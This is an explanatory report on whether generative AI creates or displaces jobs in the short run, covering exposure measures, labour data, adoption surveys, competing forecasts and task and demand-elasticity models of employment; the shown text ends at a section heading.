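# Does AI create or displace jobs in the short run? The evidence on augmentation, automation and unemployment

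## What it means for AI to create or displace jobs, and how it is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other material in response to instructions. It became a mass product in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and workers have since used such tools to draft letters, answer customers, write programs and analyse data. Economists disagree about how this has affected employment. Some see early signs that employers are hiring fewer people, especially beginners, for work that AI can do. Others think that interest rates and the aftermath of the pandemic explain most of these changes. Both groups often use the same figures, so it helps to know what those figures measure.

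A task is a unit of work, such as drafting a letter, and a job is a bundle of tasks. AI automates a task when it does what a person used to do, and it augments a worker when it helps with a task the person still does. Neither determines what happens to the job. If software starts to write a call centre's routine replies, the employer can cut staff, keep the same staff and answer more customers, or move people to the complaints the software handles badly.

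Displacement occurs when AI reduces demand for certain workers, whether employers lay people off or hire fewer of them. It is a gross loss, counted before subtracting any jobs gained elsewhere. If AI removed 100,000 call-centre jobs and added 80,000 jobs installing and supervising AI systems, the net loss would be 20,000, but the call-centre workers would not necessarily get the new jobs.

Employment can also fall without unemployment rising. US statisticians count people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. A graduate who gives up searching and returns to university, or a 60-year-old who retires early after a layoff, is out of the labour force and does not raise the unemployment rate.

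Hiring raises the number of people in work, and separations (layoffs, resignations and retirements) lower it. Take a firm with 100 employees, of whom 15 resign or retire in a normal year. If it hires 15 replacements, it still has 100 employees. If it hires only five, it has 90 a year later without laying anyone off. An employer that wants fewer people because of AI can often wait for them to leave and not replace them, which hurts job seekers, many of them young.

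The short run here means the years before firms, schools and workers have fully adjusted to AI. Firms have yet to reorganise around the technology, students are still finishing degrees they chose before it existed, and some displaced workers have not yet retrained or moved.

### Exposure scores

No official statistic records whether someone lost a job because of AI. Researchers instead give each occupation an exposure score, based on how much of its work AI could do or speed up, and then check whether occupations with high scores fare differently from the rest.

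One widely used set of scores comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O\*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters, and separately OpenAI's model GPT-4, sorted the work into three classes. A task went into E0 if a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) would save little or no time, or would lower the quality of the result. It went into E1 if the chatbot alone could cut the time by at least half at the same quality. It went into E2 if a saving of that size would need extra software on top of the model. The shares of E1 and E2 tasks in an occupation then give three scores:

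- α = E1, a lower bound
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2, an upper bound

Suppose an office job consists of ten equally important tasks, two of them E1, four E2 and four E0. Its α is 0.2, its β is 0.4 and its ζ is 0.6. On the β measure, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed.

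In 2021, Edward Felten and two co-authors used a different method, comparing the abilities each occupation requires with those AI systems had demonstrated. A job scores high if it relies on things AI can already do.

A high score on either measure predicts change, but not whether employers will need more or fewer people. Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure as potential impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". An employer whose staff need half the time for a task can serve the same customers with fewer people. It can also charge less, and if customers then buy much more, it may need more people than before. The outcome depends partly on the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent), which the scoring procedure does not measure.

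The scores are also less precise than they look. The human raters knew language models well but knew little about most of the occupations, and their labels matched GPT-4's in only about two-thirds of cases. Barbers came out as fairly exposed because the method ignores how much each task matters to the job. The ratings reflect what models could do in early 2023, and Cohere (2026), an AI company, criticises policy analysts for applying such fixed scores to other years and countries. The method is better suited to finding job losses than gains, because it covers only existing occupations and not those that AI may create.

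One remedy is to record what people actually do with AI. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, built a measure of "observed exposure" that, according to TechInformed, draws on real use of Anthropic's model Claude as well as on theoretical capability. But whoever classifies a chat usually cannot see the user's occupation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were labelled as editing written material, while only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. Lawyers and researchers often edit, but O\*NET counts their editing as part of drafting legal documents or writing reports.

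Bick and colleagues' Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of about 5,000 US adults a quarter, shows workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asks which ones they perform and which of those AI helps with. Only 30% of customer service representatives used generative AI at work, compared with the 61% implied by their ζ score. Receptionists, bank tellers and insurance clerks also used it much less than their scores implied, perhaps because of confidential data, compliance rules and rigid procedures. Construction equipment operators used it more than predicted, at 61% rather than 20%. The figures for single occupations should be treated with some caution, because an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included. Across all occupations, the Felten score accounted for 53% of the variation in use, ζ for 50% and α for less than 5%.

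The choice of score therefore matters, but even a good score describes only the average for an occupation. Occupation explained less than a fifth of the variation in which individual workers used AI. A study that treats every customer service representative as "exposed" mixes users with a larger number of non-users, which tends to make any effect of AI use harder to detect.

### Where the employment figures come from

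After ranking occupations, researchers need to know how many people work in each one. They commonly use five kinds of data, whose gaps differ enough to explain some of the disagreement.

Household surveys cover the widest range of people. Government interviewers for the Current Population Survey ask a sample of US households every month who worked, who looked for work and in what occupation. The survey yields the official unemployment rate, and it includes the self-employed and people without jobs. However, its sample is too small to measure modest changes within narrow groups. Four monthly rounds in 2025 and 2026 contained about 158,000 employed people aged 18 to 64, or roughly 40,000 a month. If one in twelve of them is aged 22 to 25, and a researcher splits that group into five levels of exposure to AI, each level has fewer than 700 people, too few to distinguish a change of one or two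 percentage points from sampling noise.

The payroll company ADP processes wages for many US employers, and its records show workers' exact occupation, age and month of employment. However, they cover only ADP's clients. The best-known study of young workers uses only firms that were in the data for five years running, so it leaves out jobs at new firms. The records also don't show whether a missing worker is unemployed, at university, or working for a firm that uses another payroll company.

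Weekly data on claims for unemployment benefits give early warning of mass layoffs. They are nearly useless for detecting a hiring freeze, because graduates who have never held a job and people who resign usually cannot claim. Job postings do show changes in hiring plans quickly, and by occupation. But a posting may not lead to a hire, one posting can represent several vacancies or none, and many employers fill jobs without advertising.

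The remaining method is to survey firms and ask whether AI changed their number of staff. The accuracy of the answers depends on how much respondents know and how candid they are. Brookings, a Washington research institute, notes in a review of the evidence that executives face constant questions about how they use AI, and that a chief executive would rather credit AI for a hiring freeze than admit hiring too many people after the pandemic.

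### Comparing exposed and less exposed workers

Employment changes for many reasons, so a fall after November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, proves little by itself. The standard method for isolating AI's effect is called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how employment or unemployment changed after that date for workers in highly exposed occupations and for workers in barely exposed ones, then subtract one change from the other. A recession or a general rise in interest rates should affect both groups, and the subtraction removes any effect that is the same for both.

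*What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), for example, used the Felten scores and the Current Population Survey to compare changes in unemployment since 2022. Unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. The difference of −0.08 points gives no sign that AI raised unemployment among exposed workers as a whole.

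That reading holds only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI, and they differ in many other ways. Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, and Brookings says that pandemic over-hiring, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant labour may have affected them differently from other jobs in the same years.

Researchers can check whether the gap between the groups was already widening before November 2022. If it was steady until then and widened afterwards, AI is at least a plausible cause. If it was already widening, there is a pre-trend, which something other than AI must have caused. Suppose hiring in exposed occupations had been falling by two per cent a year relative to other occupations since early 2022, and continued to fall at that rate through 2024. A researcher who simply compared hiring before and after November 2022 would find a large relative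 fall and attribute all of it to AI, even though the rate of decline did not change when AI arrived. Researchers can subtract the earlier trend, but they must then assume it would have continued at the same pace, and a trend that began with a temporary shock may well have faded.

Several researchers have found that demand for workers in occupations exposed to AI began to weaken in 2022, after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March but before ChatGPT's public release. AI could still have had a later effect, but the estimated size of that effect depends heavily on how researchers account for the earlier decline.

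Even a clean comparison between workers exposed to AI and a less exposed group measures only the difference between them, not the change in total employment. If AI made every employer a little more reluctant to hire, employment would fall in both groups and the difference would not show the loss. If call-centre agents lost their jobs and took warehouse work, employment would fall in the exposed group and rise in the comparison group, so the difference would overstate the net loss.

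### How far adoption has gone

The comparison also assumes that people in exposed jobs started using AI after 2022, but few firms used it at first. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that when the Census Bureau began asking businesses about AI in September 2023, 3.7% said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025, about 10% said so. Any effect of AI on hiring in 2023 would therefore have to come from a small minority of firms, from staff using chatbots on their own initiative, or from employers changing their hiring in anticipation of AI.

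In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to AI use in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18% purely because of the wording. The growth since then has been real, with the share of US employer businesses using AI rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied. The Bureau then changed the wording again, this time under an executive order. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes how businesses now report on "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term replaces AI. The new name seems to have made little difference, as the first two results under it were 24.2% and 25.0%.

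Other measures give very different numbers.

| Measure | Whose use | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Census Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses, large and small counting equally | 25.0%, to 1 November 2026 |
| Same survey, weighted by employment | Businesses, in proportion to their staff | 32%, November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | Businesses, in proportion to their staff; executives answer | 78%, November 2025 |
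| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers aged 18 to 64, generative AI only | 40.5%, August 2026 |
| Gallup | Employees who use AI at least weekly | 28%, published October 2026 |
| Ramp spending data | Ramp's business customers that pay for AI | More than half, September 2026 |

Much of the spread in estimates of AI adoption comes from what researchers count. Suppose a town has nine shops with five workers each and one insurer with 500. Only the insurer uses AI, and 200 of its staff use it. In this town, 10% of firms have adopted AI, about 92% of workers have an employer that uses it, and about 37% of workers use it themselves. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms and 56% of employment, and that large firms are the most likely to use AI. About 41% of large firms reported using it by October 2026, compared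 with 21% to 28% of firms with fewer than 100 staff.

Allen attributes a considerable share of the gap between the Census survey and the executive survey to firm size, but firm size can hardly explain most of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, weighted the Bureau's responses by employment for roughly the same months, which raised reported AI use from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the executives' 78%. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from how people understand the question and who answers it. Allen suggests that firms may take the Census question to mean only substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Around a tenth of Census respondents say they do not know. Executives also reported high use in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the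 United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI.

The highest figures for firms' spending on AI also call for caution. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes more than half of "all businesses" as paying for AI in September 2026. The data come from Ramp, which sells expense-management software, and SIEPR notes that Ramp's customers lean towards technology firms. The Gallup figure, which Chalfant (2026) reported in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, leaves out occasional users, but that explains less than half of the gap between it and the household survey. Allen shows that in November 2025, 40.7% of workers in the household survey used generative AI for their jobs at all, and 35.2% had used it for their jobs in the previous week.

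The household survey is the most direct measure of the effect on workers. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, the share of workers using generative AI fell from 45% in May 2026 to 40.5% in August, about the same as the previous November. The drop looks too large to be sampling error alone, but one round of an online panel is weak evidence that use is declining, particularly since the Census figure for businesses rose over the same months.

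Generative AI is widely used, but it took up only 5.3% of all working hours in the August survey, and respondents' estimates implied a saving of 2.1% of hours. Savings of that size would be hard to detect in national employment totals even if employers cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved. An effect on jobs would be easier to detect in the occupations where people use AI most, because the savings are not spread evenly.

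## The main answers and the case for each

Workers report time savings small enough to be consistent with several accounts of how AI is affecting jobs. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts the forecasts into three camps. The "patient" expect AI to displace and assist workers gradually, over several decades. The "alarmed" expect it to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about ten years, and the "excited" expect it to create more work than it removes. Economists at Stanford look instead at the recent past, and argue that employers already hire fewer young people for work that AI can do.

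### AI has changed little so far and will work slowly

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they expect those effects to come slowly even if AI capabilities continue to advance rapidly.

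In their account, a new capability has to pass through four stages before it changes many jobs. A laboratory trains a model that can do something new, and a company builds a usable product around it. People then have to learn when the product helps and when it fails. Finally, organisations and laws have to adapt, which often requires many parties to agree. For example, an insurer with a model that can assess claims still needs software that reads its old files, staff who can spot a bad decision, and a regulator who accepts automated assessments. A better model might help with the files and the bad decisions, but it won't change the regulator's rules.

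Narayanan and Kapoor support this with figures on how people use AI once they have access to it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. The share of US doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Both figures are now old, and the first is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single design change, having ChatGPT choose the model automatically, dramatically increased the use of thinking models.

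They also find that AI often speeds up steps that were not holding the work back, and that in competitive fields such as law the gains can feed an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft twice as many motions, the lawyers have more to read and the case may end no sooner. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Narayanan compares work to a sandwich whose bun grows while the meat shrinks, with more checking and supervision around a smaller core of tasks.

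Other members of the patient camp rely more on the technology's limits. Tawil points out that if a model is right 99% of the time, someone may still have to check all of its work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on freelance projects that take a person several days, and in March 2026 the best system completed only 4.17% of them to a professional standard. But on 220 shorter professional tasks, expert judges rated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released that month, as equal to or better than human work 83% of the time. Arguments from technical limits can go out of date within months. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on those limits, which makes it more durable and harder to refute.

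Some employment data fit the view that AI is changing employment slowly. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* found that the US mix of occupations has changed only marginally faster since ChatGPT's launch than it did after computers and the internet arrived. It also found that the faster change began before ChatGPT.

Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, reaches a similar view from studying labour markets. He thinks AI's average effect has been very small so far, although software development has changed a good deal, and he expects the rest to take years and probably decades. He imagines a long series of transitions at irregular intervals, some rapid, in which particular groups lose pay or have to change occupation while total unemployment barely changes.

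This answer predicts little change in the totals over the next two years. When *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, asked Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 would look like, they replied "pretty much like the world in 2025". Berger's forecast is easier to test. He is reasonably confident that AI will not cause unemployment as bad as that of 2009 to 2013, or worse, for longer than that period lasted. He also advises readers not to trust confident predictions about the labour market, including his own.

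Narayanan and Kapoor say that a technical breakthrough alone should not make anyone doubt their view. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves. They plan a tracker to identify when AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) become capable enough to transform work in a given field. If agents pass that point and employers reorganise within a year or two, the non-technical barriers are weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

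### Displacement has begun, in the form of junior jobs not offered

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found a 16% relative decline in employment in ADP's payroll records among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers held up.

Their reading has a plausible mechanism. Junior roles often consist of routine research, analysis and writing, which SIEPR observes AI can now largely do, so employers can leave these roles unfilled. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that its managers had to explain why AI would not be doing a job before they got approval to fill it. Such a rule makes it harder for beginners to find work without putting current employees out of a job.

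The claim is more modest than much of its publicity. In a piece for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), one of the co-authors says they had believed that AI had at most a minimal effect on the labour market, mainly because the government's household survey showed so little. The payroll results moved the co-author towards thinking that AI is responsible for "some meaningful share" of the slowdown in entry-level hiring. The co-author adds that how much the results should change anyone else's mind depends on what that person believed beforehand and how credible they find the data.

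The canary comparison suggests that as more employers use AI, junior employment in exposed occupations should fall further behind, and the decline should eventually reach more experienced workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks employment by age and exposure in its Canaries Dashboard, introduced in *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). If junior hiring recovered as interest rates fell and the effects of pandemic over-hiring faded, while firms' use of AI kept rising, AI would look like a minor cause. A decline of the same size among beginners whose work AI cannot do would also weaken the case that AI is holding down junior employment.

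Critics focus on the decline that began before ChatGPT. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh*, finds it among the youngest software developers too and attributes it to a cooling of the whole US labour market. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors have partly revised their position on this. SIEPR reports that after they added controls for other causes, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024. AI would then account for less of the decline, but by 2024 many more firms were using it and the models were much better.

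### Displacement is still to come

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He thought it very possible that the economy would grow at 10% a year while 20% of people had no job.

Tawil divides the alarmed position into three premises: AI systems will soon be able to do most of the tasks in most white-collar professions, employers will adopt them quickly, and new jobs will not make up for those lost. The third matters most, because past technologies also removed a great deal of work without leaving a large part of the population idle. Amodei replies that earlier machines improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people clear roles beside them, while AI is improving within a few years at many kinds of office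 work at once. A paralegal who retrains as a financial analyst may find that AI has taken over the junior work there too.

He expected the change to look sudden. At the time people mostly used AI for augmentation, but he thought use would shift towards automation in as little as a couple of years. Axios describes the sequence he and others fear, in which employers first stop creating jobs, then stop filling the jobs of people who leave, and finally replace existing staff with AI. On this view, weak junior hiring with few layoffs could be an early stage of wider job losses.

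Berger objects that people who forecast both a boom and mass unemployment rarely explain who would use all the extra output. Tawil reports a partial answer from those alarmed about jobs, which is that companies profiting from AI may spend the money on data centres and further automation, so that spending rises without much new demand for labour. It is unclear whether that spending could absorb the output of an economy growing at 10% a year.

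Amodei's emphasis has changed more than once. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May, on stage with JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, he invoked the Jevons paradox, the 19th-century observation that more efficient steam engines raised total coal consumption. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). He added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could still cause a big disruption.

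Lichtenberg suggests that the softer tone came from either new evidence or the political damage of predicting a bloodbath. It did not last long. In June, Amodei wrote that AI might cause significant and enduring job loss, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", as Business Today's *We should do everything we can to prevent it* (2026) reports. He has said that he gives these warnings so that governments and companies can prepare. His proposals include better data on displacement and incentives for employers to keep staff (Fortune, 2026).

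But his own company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, said in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*). The unemployment rate was 4.2% that June. He reasons that there is no occupation on the government's list for which Claude handles all the tasks, and that complex work still needs people to direct the systems and catch their mistakes. He accepts that AI could have far larger effects if it begins to automate innovation.

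*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which McCrory also co-wrote, models three paths for the US economy up to 2030. On the modest path, AI raises unemployment by about a tenth of a percentage point. On the extreme path, annual growth reaches 15% and almost one office worker in five is unemployed, according to Euronews' summary, *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026). Unemployment across the whole economy reaches 11.9% on that path. The model therefore reaches only the lower end of Amodei's range, even on its most drastic assumptions. The researchers give no probabilities, so the model shows what his forecast requires but not how likely it is.

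The investment bank Goldman Sachs also expects AI to displace workers, but it puts more weight on the business cycle. In its 2027 outlook, which Lichtenberg describes, the bank forecasts one more year of low hiring and few layoffs before displacement has a larger impact. Its economists argue that automation reduces employment only slightly while the economy is healthy and much more in a slowdown. They forecast no recession in 2027, so they expect the main effect later.

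Forecasts of delayed displacement are hard to test in good times, because the labour market would look calm whether displacement was delayed or never going to happen. Goldman's version can be tested in the next recession. It will have been wrong if employers cut exposed jobs no more than others, or refill them in the recovery. In the Axios interview, Amodei answered sceptics with a question, "Well, what if they're right?", and named no result that would change his mind. But his forecast includes numbers and a date. For it to be right, unemployment would have to more than double from its June 2026 level by May 2030, with AI as the main cause.

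### AI raises the demand for labour

People who expect AI to increase employment begin by claiming that human wants have no fixed limit. In *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) notes that John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that automation would bring a 15-hour working week. Automation did free up labour, but people found other productive uses for it. The firm accepts that AI will eliminate some tasks and compress some roles, but argues that this won't cause permanent unemployment across the economy, because workers who can produce more are more valuable to employers.

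Tawil describes three ways the new demand could arise. Some of it appears inside existing jobs, as when a sales representative leaves untargeted emails to software and spends the time on customised pitches. Some appears elsewhere in the economy, when customers who pay less for legal or software services spend the savings on restaurants, building work or therapy. The rest comes from businesses that AI makes possible. In one experiment, researchers from INSEAD and Harvard Business School trained randomly chosen start-ups to use AI, and those firms earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. This is good evidence that AI can help small firms grow, but it doesn't show that they hire more people. Those alarmed about AI fear that such lean firms will take business from competitors with larger staffs.

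People who hold this view differ in how sure they are. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, writes that "technology doesn't destroy jobs and never will". The economist David Autor thinks AI could restore middle-class work if employers and governments use it well, but calls this "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". He considers demand for healthcare, education and computer code almost limitless. This is less obvious for other services. Tawil, for instance, doubts that companies would sue twice as often if legal services cost half as much.

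Neither Andreessen nor Autor gives dates, but the argument implies that over the next two years employment should hold up or grow in occupations where AI cuts costs and customers respond strongly to price. Software is the obvious case to check, and Berger notes that developers' share of US employment has risen over the past year. The argument would look wrong if prices fell and output rose in the exposed industries, but employers still cut staff and the people they let go did not find work elsewhere. That outcome would contradict Andreessen's "never" but would be consistent with Autor's conditional claim.

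Even if the optimists are right about the end result, their case is weaker in the short run, because new demand takes time to appear and workers take time to retrain for it. Firms can also choose what to do with the time AI saves. According to Lichtenberg, Amodei said at the May event that a company can do the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the resources it has, which takes creativity.

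### Which answers can be true together

Several of these positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people or different years. Suppose again that one worker in twelve is aged 22 to 25 and that a fifth of those, or about 1.7% of all workers, are in the most exposed occupations. A 16% fall in their employment would then remove less than 0.3% of all jobs. So Brynjolfsson and his co-authors could be right about young workers while Berger is right that the average effect is very small. Berger thinks AI probably contributes to the higher unemployment of young graduates but doesn't fully explain it.

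Employment could still grow later even if junior jobs are lost now. Tawil counts both Brynjolfsson and Autor among the conditional optimists. For 2027, Goldman's forecast is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and the modest scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* has an economic impact something like the internet's. The answers could also come true one after another. Tawil suggests that practical obstacles might slow adoption for some years until a research breakthrough removes them, and that either the fears of the alarmed or the hopes of the excited could then come true suddenly.

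Some of the claims are incompatible. The prediction that AI will cause unemployment of 10% to 20% by 2030 contradicts the view that its effects will take decades, and predictions of lasting job loss contradict Andreessen's claim that this will "never" happen. These conflicts stem from four disagreements.

The answers differ partly over what the data show. McCrory finds that unemployment has not worsened for the workers most exposed to AI relative to others, although he too sees softer hiring of young people. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors use payroll data and find a marked decline in one age group. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* treats all early findings, whether reassuring or alarming, as weak signals, because lasting effects would probably take years to appear in the statistics.

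Scherer and the Stanford group agree that junior employment fell, but Scherer attributes the fall to a labour market that was cooling anyway, while the Stanford group attributes a meaningful share of it to AI.

The third disagreement is over whether history is a guide to AI's effect on jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from history that powerful technologies spread slowly, and Andreessen concludes that they create more jobs than they destroy. AI could follow one of these patterns without the other. Amodei doubts it will follow either, because he thinks AI reproduces human cognition in general rather than one kind of work.

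The last factor is speed, which matters most in practice. If AI displaced 5% of workers over 20 years, retirement and ordinary job changes could absorb much of the loss. If it displaced the same share over two years, many people would be looking for work at once, even if enough new jobs eventually appeared.

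## How the same tool can raise or lower employment

All of these forecasts rest on assumptions about how employers and customers respond when AI makes a piece of work cheaper. A chatbot that only helps support agents can still reduce the number of agents an employer needs. Software that takes over a bookkeeper's data entry can bring the bookkeeper more work, because small businesses that used to do their own accounts can now afford the lower fee.

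### What happens when software takes over a task

Economists often analyse such cases with the task model that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) use in *Automation and New Tasks*. In this model, production is a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. When machines take over a task, each unit of output needs less labour (the displacement effect). If the machines are cheaper than the people were, prices fall, customers buy more of the product or spend what they save on other things, and firms need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, which brings labour back into production (the reinstatement effect).

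Suppose a firm employs 100 people to process claims for several insurers, and the work consists of ten tasks that each take up a tenth of their time. Software then takes over two of the tasks, so the firm needs only 80 people for the same number of claims. If the software costs a quarter of the wages it saves, the cost of processing a claim falls by 15%. If the firm passes this saving on to the insurers and they send it 10% more claims, it needs 88 people. It may also need five people to investigate the cases the software gets wrong, which brings the total to 93. Without any new tasks, it would have needed 25% more claims to get back to 100 employees.

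Now suppose the software costs 90% of the wages it saves. It still does the work of 20 people, but the cost of handling a claim falls by only 2%, so the insurers have little reason to send more claims. Software that is barely cheaper than people can therefore be worse for employment than software that is far cheaper.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks always raise the demand for labour, while automation can raise or lower it. They attribute the slower employment growth of the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. New tasks also tend to come later than the job losses, because someone first has to think of them and organise the work.

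Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They distinguish five types of technology: those that make workers better at their existing tasks, improve existing machines, automate tasks, let less specialised people do expert work, or create new tasks. They consider only those that create new tasks unambiguously good for workers, so a tool that makes people better at their existing work may not benefit them.

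### The role of customer demand

The effect of a purely augmenting tool is easiest to see in a business where every worker does the same thing. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives it for a competitive industry. Let L be the number of workers and a the output of each, so that total output is a × L. Competition pushes the price down to the labour cost of one unit, which is the wage w divided by a:

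p = w / a

Customers buy a quantity D(p) at that price. The industry produces what customers buy, so employment is

L = D(p) / a

Higher productivity appears in this equation twice. It lowers the number of workers per unit, and it lowers the price, which raises the number of units sold. To see which effect is stronger, suppose the elasticity of demand is a constant e, so that D(p) = k × p^(−e), where k is the size of the market. Putting w / a in place of p gives

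L = k × w^(−e) × a^(e−1)

If the wage and the size of the market do not change, employment is proportional to a^(e−1). It rises with productivity if e is above 1, falls if e is below 1, and stays the same if e equals 1.

Suppose a call centre with 100 agents answers calls for other companies and charges by the call. An AI assistant lets each agent handle 15% more calls, the average gain in a customer-support study that *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites. The price per call falls by 13%, because 1 / 1.15 is about 0.87. The number of agents then depends on how many more calls the clients buy.

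| Elasticity of demand | Change in calls bought | Agents needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +7.2% | 93.3 | −6.7% |
| 1 | +15% | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | +32% | 115 | +15% |

Every row has the same assistant and the same gain per agent, and no caller ever speaks to a machine. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives a starker example. Ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then each becomes able to make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs.

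Faster progress makes the job gains or losses larger. If the agents became twice as productive, employment would fall by 29% at an elasticity of 0.5 and double at an elasticity of 2. Bessen concludes that, as long as people remain part of the work, we cannot predict whether a technology will destroy jobs from its pace alone.

For call centres, the top row of the table is probably the realistic one. People ring a telephone company because something has gone wrong, and they won't ring twice as often because the company pays less for each call. Cheaper support can lower the price of a contract, but if support is 5% of that price, a 13% saving on support lowers it by only about 0.7%. Even if the elasticity of demand for contracts were 2, the company would sell only about 1.3% more contracts, and the call centre would need 12% fewer agents. The outlook for agents' jobs is better if companies respond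 to cheaper calls by offering telephone support where they now offer only email.

Elasticities also change over time. Bessen argues that people use a product for its most valuable purposes first. When cloth was expensive, a fall in its price let many people buy clothes they could not afford before, and later falls let them buy curtains. Eventually they had most of the cloth they wanted. He estimates very roughly that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth in the United States was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. AI could likewise raise employment in a service that many people cannot yet afford, and lower it once most of them have enough.

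### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that customers receive the whole saving. If the call centre has no serious competitors, it can hold its price and keep the saving from the 15% productivity gain as profit. Sales then stay the same, and the centre needs 13% fewer agents whatever the elasticity. If it passes on half of the saving and the elasticity is 2, sales rise by about 14%, which leaves employment almost unchanged. Productivity gains therefore create jobs in an industry only if customers respond strongly to lower prices and competition pushes firms to lower them. The owners may spend their extra profit in ways that create jobs, but probably not for call-centre agents.

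Prices also take time to change. A call centre may have agreed a price per call for the next two years, and until the contract ends its clients have no reason to buy more calls. The tool makes agents faster from the start, so employment may fall at first and recover only when the clients negotiate a lower price. The short-run effect on jobs can therefore be worse than the long-run effect given by the formula.

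Wages may change as well. If the agents got a 15% pay rise to match their higher output, the labour cost of a call would not fall, and the centre would again need 13% fewer agents. If the assistant made the job easier to learn, wages could fall instead, which would lower the price further and increase sales. The simple formula also leaves out the cost of the AI itself.

Finally, the formula includes the number of calls but not their quality. Better service can attract customers at any given price, and poor service can create extra work because people have to get in touch again about the same problem. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured speed and quality in an experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, which gave randomly chosen customer-service agents an AI assistant. The assistant diagnosed a customer's problem and suggested a solution, which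 the agents could use, change or ignore.

On average, agents with the assistant finished chats sooner and received higher ratings. Customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days, so the agents were not faster because they left more problems unsolved. But among the fifth of agents with the best ratings before the experiment, ratings fell and more customers came back. These agents handled several chats at once, and when they used AI they spent longer away from each one. A company that looked only at average speed would overestimate how much work its best agents could take on.

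### A little help with everything or a lot with one task

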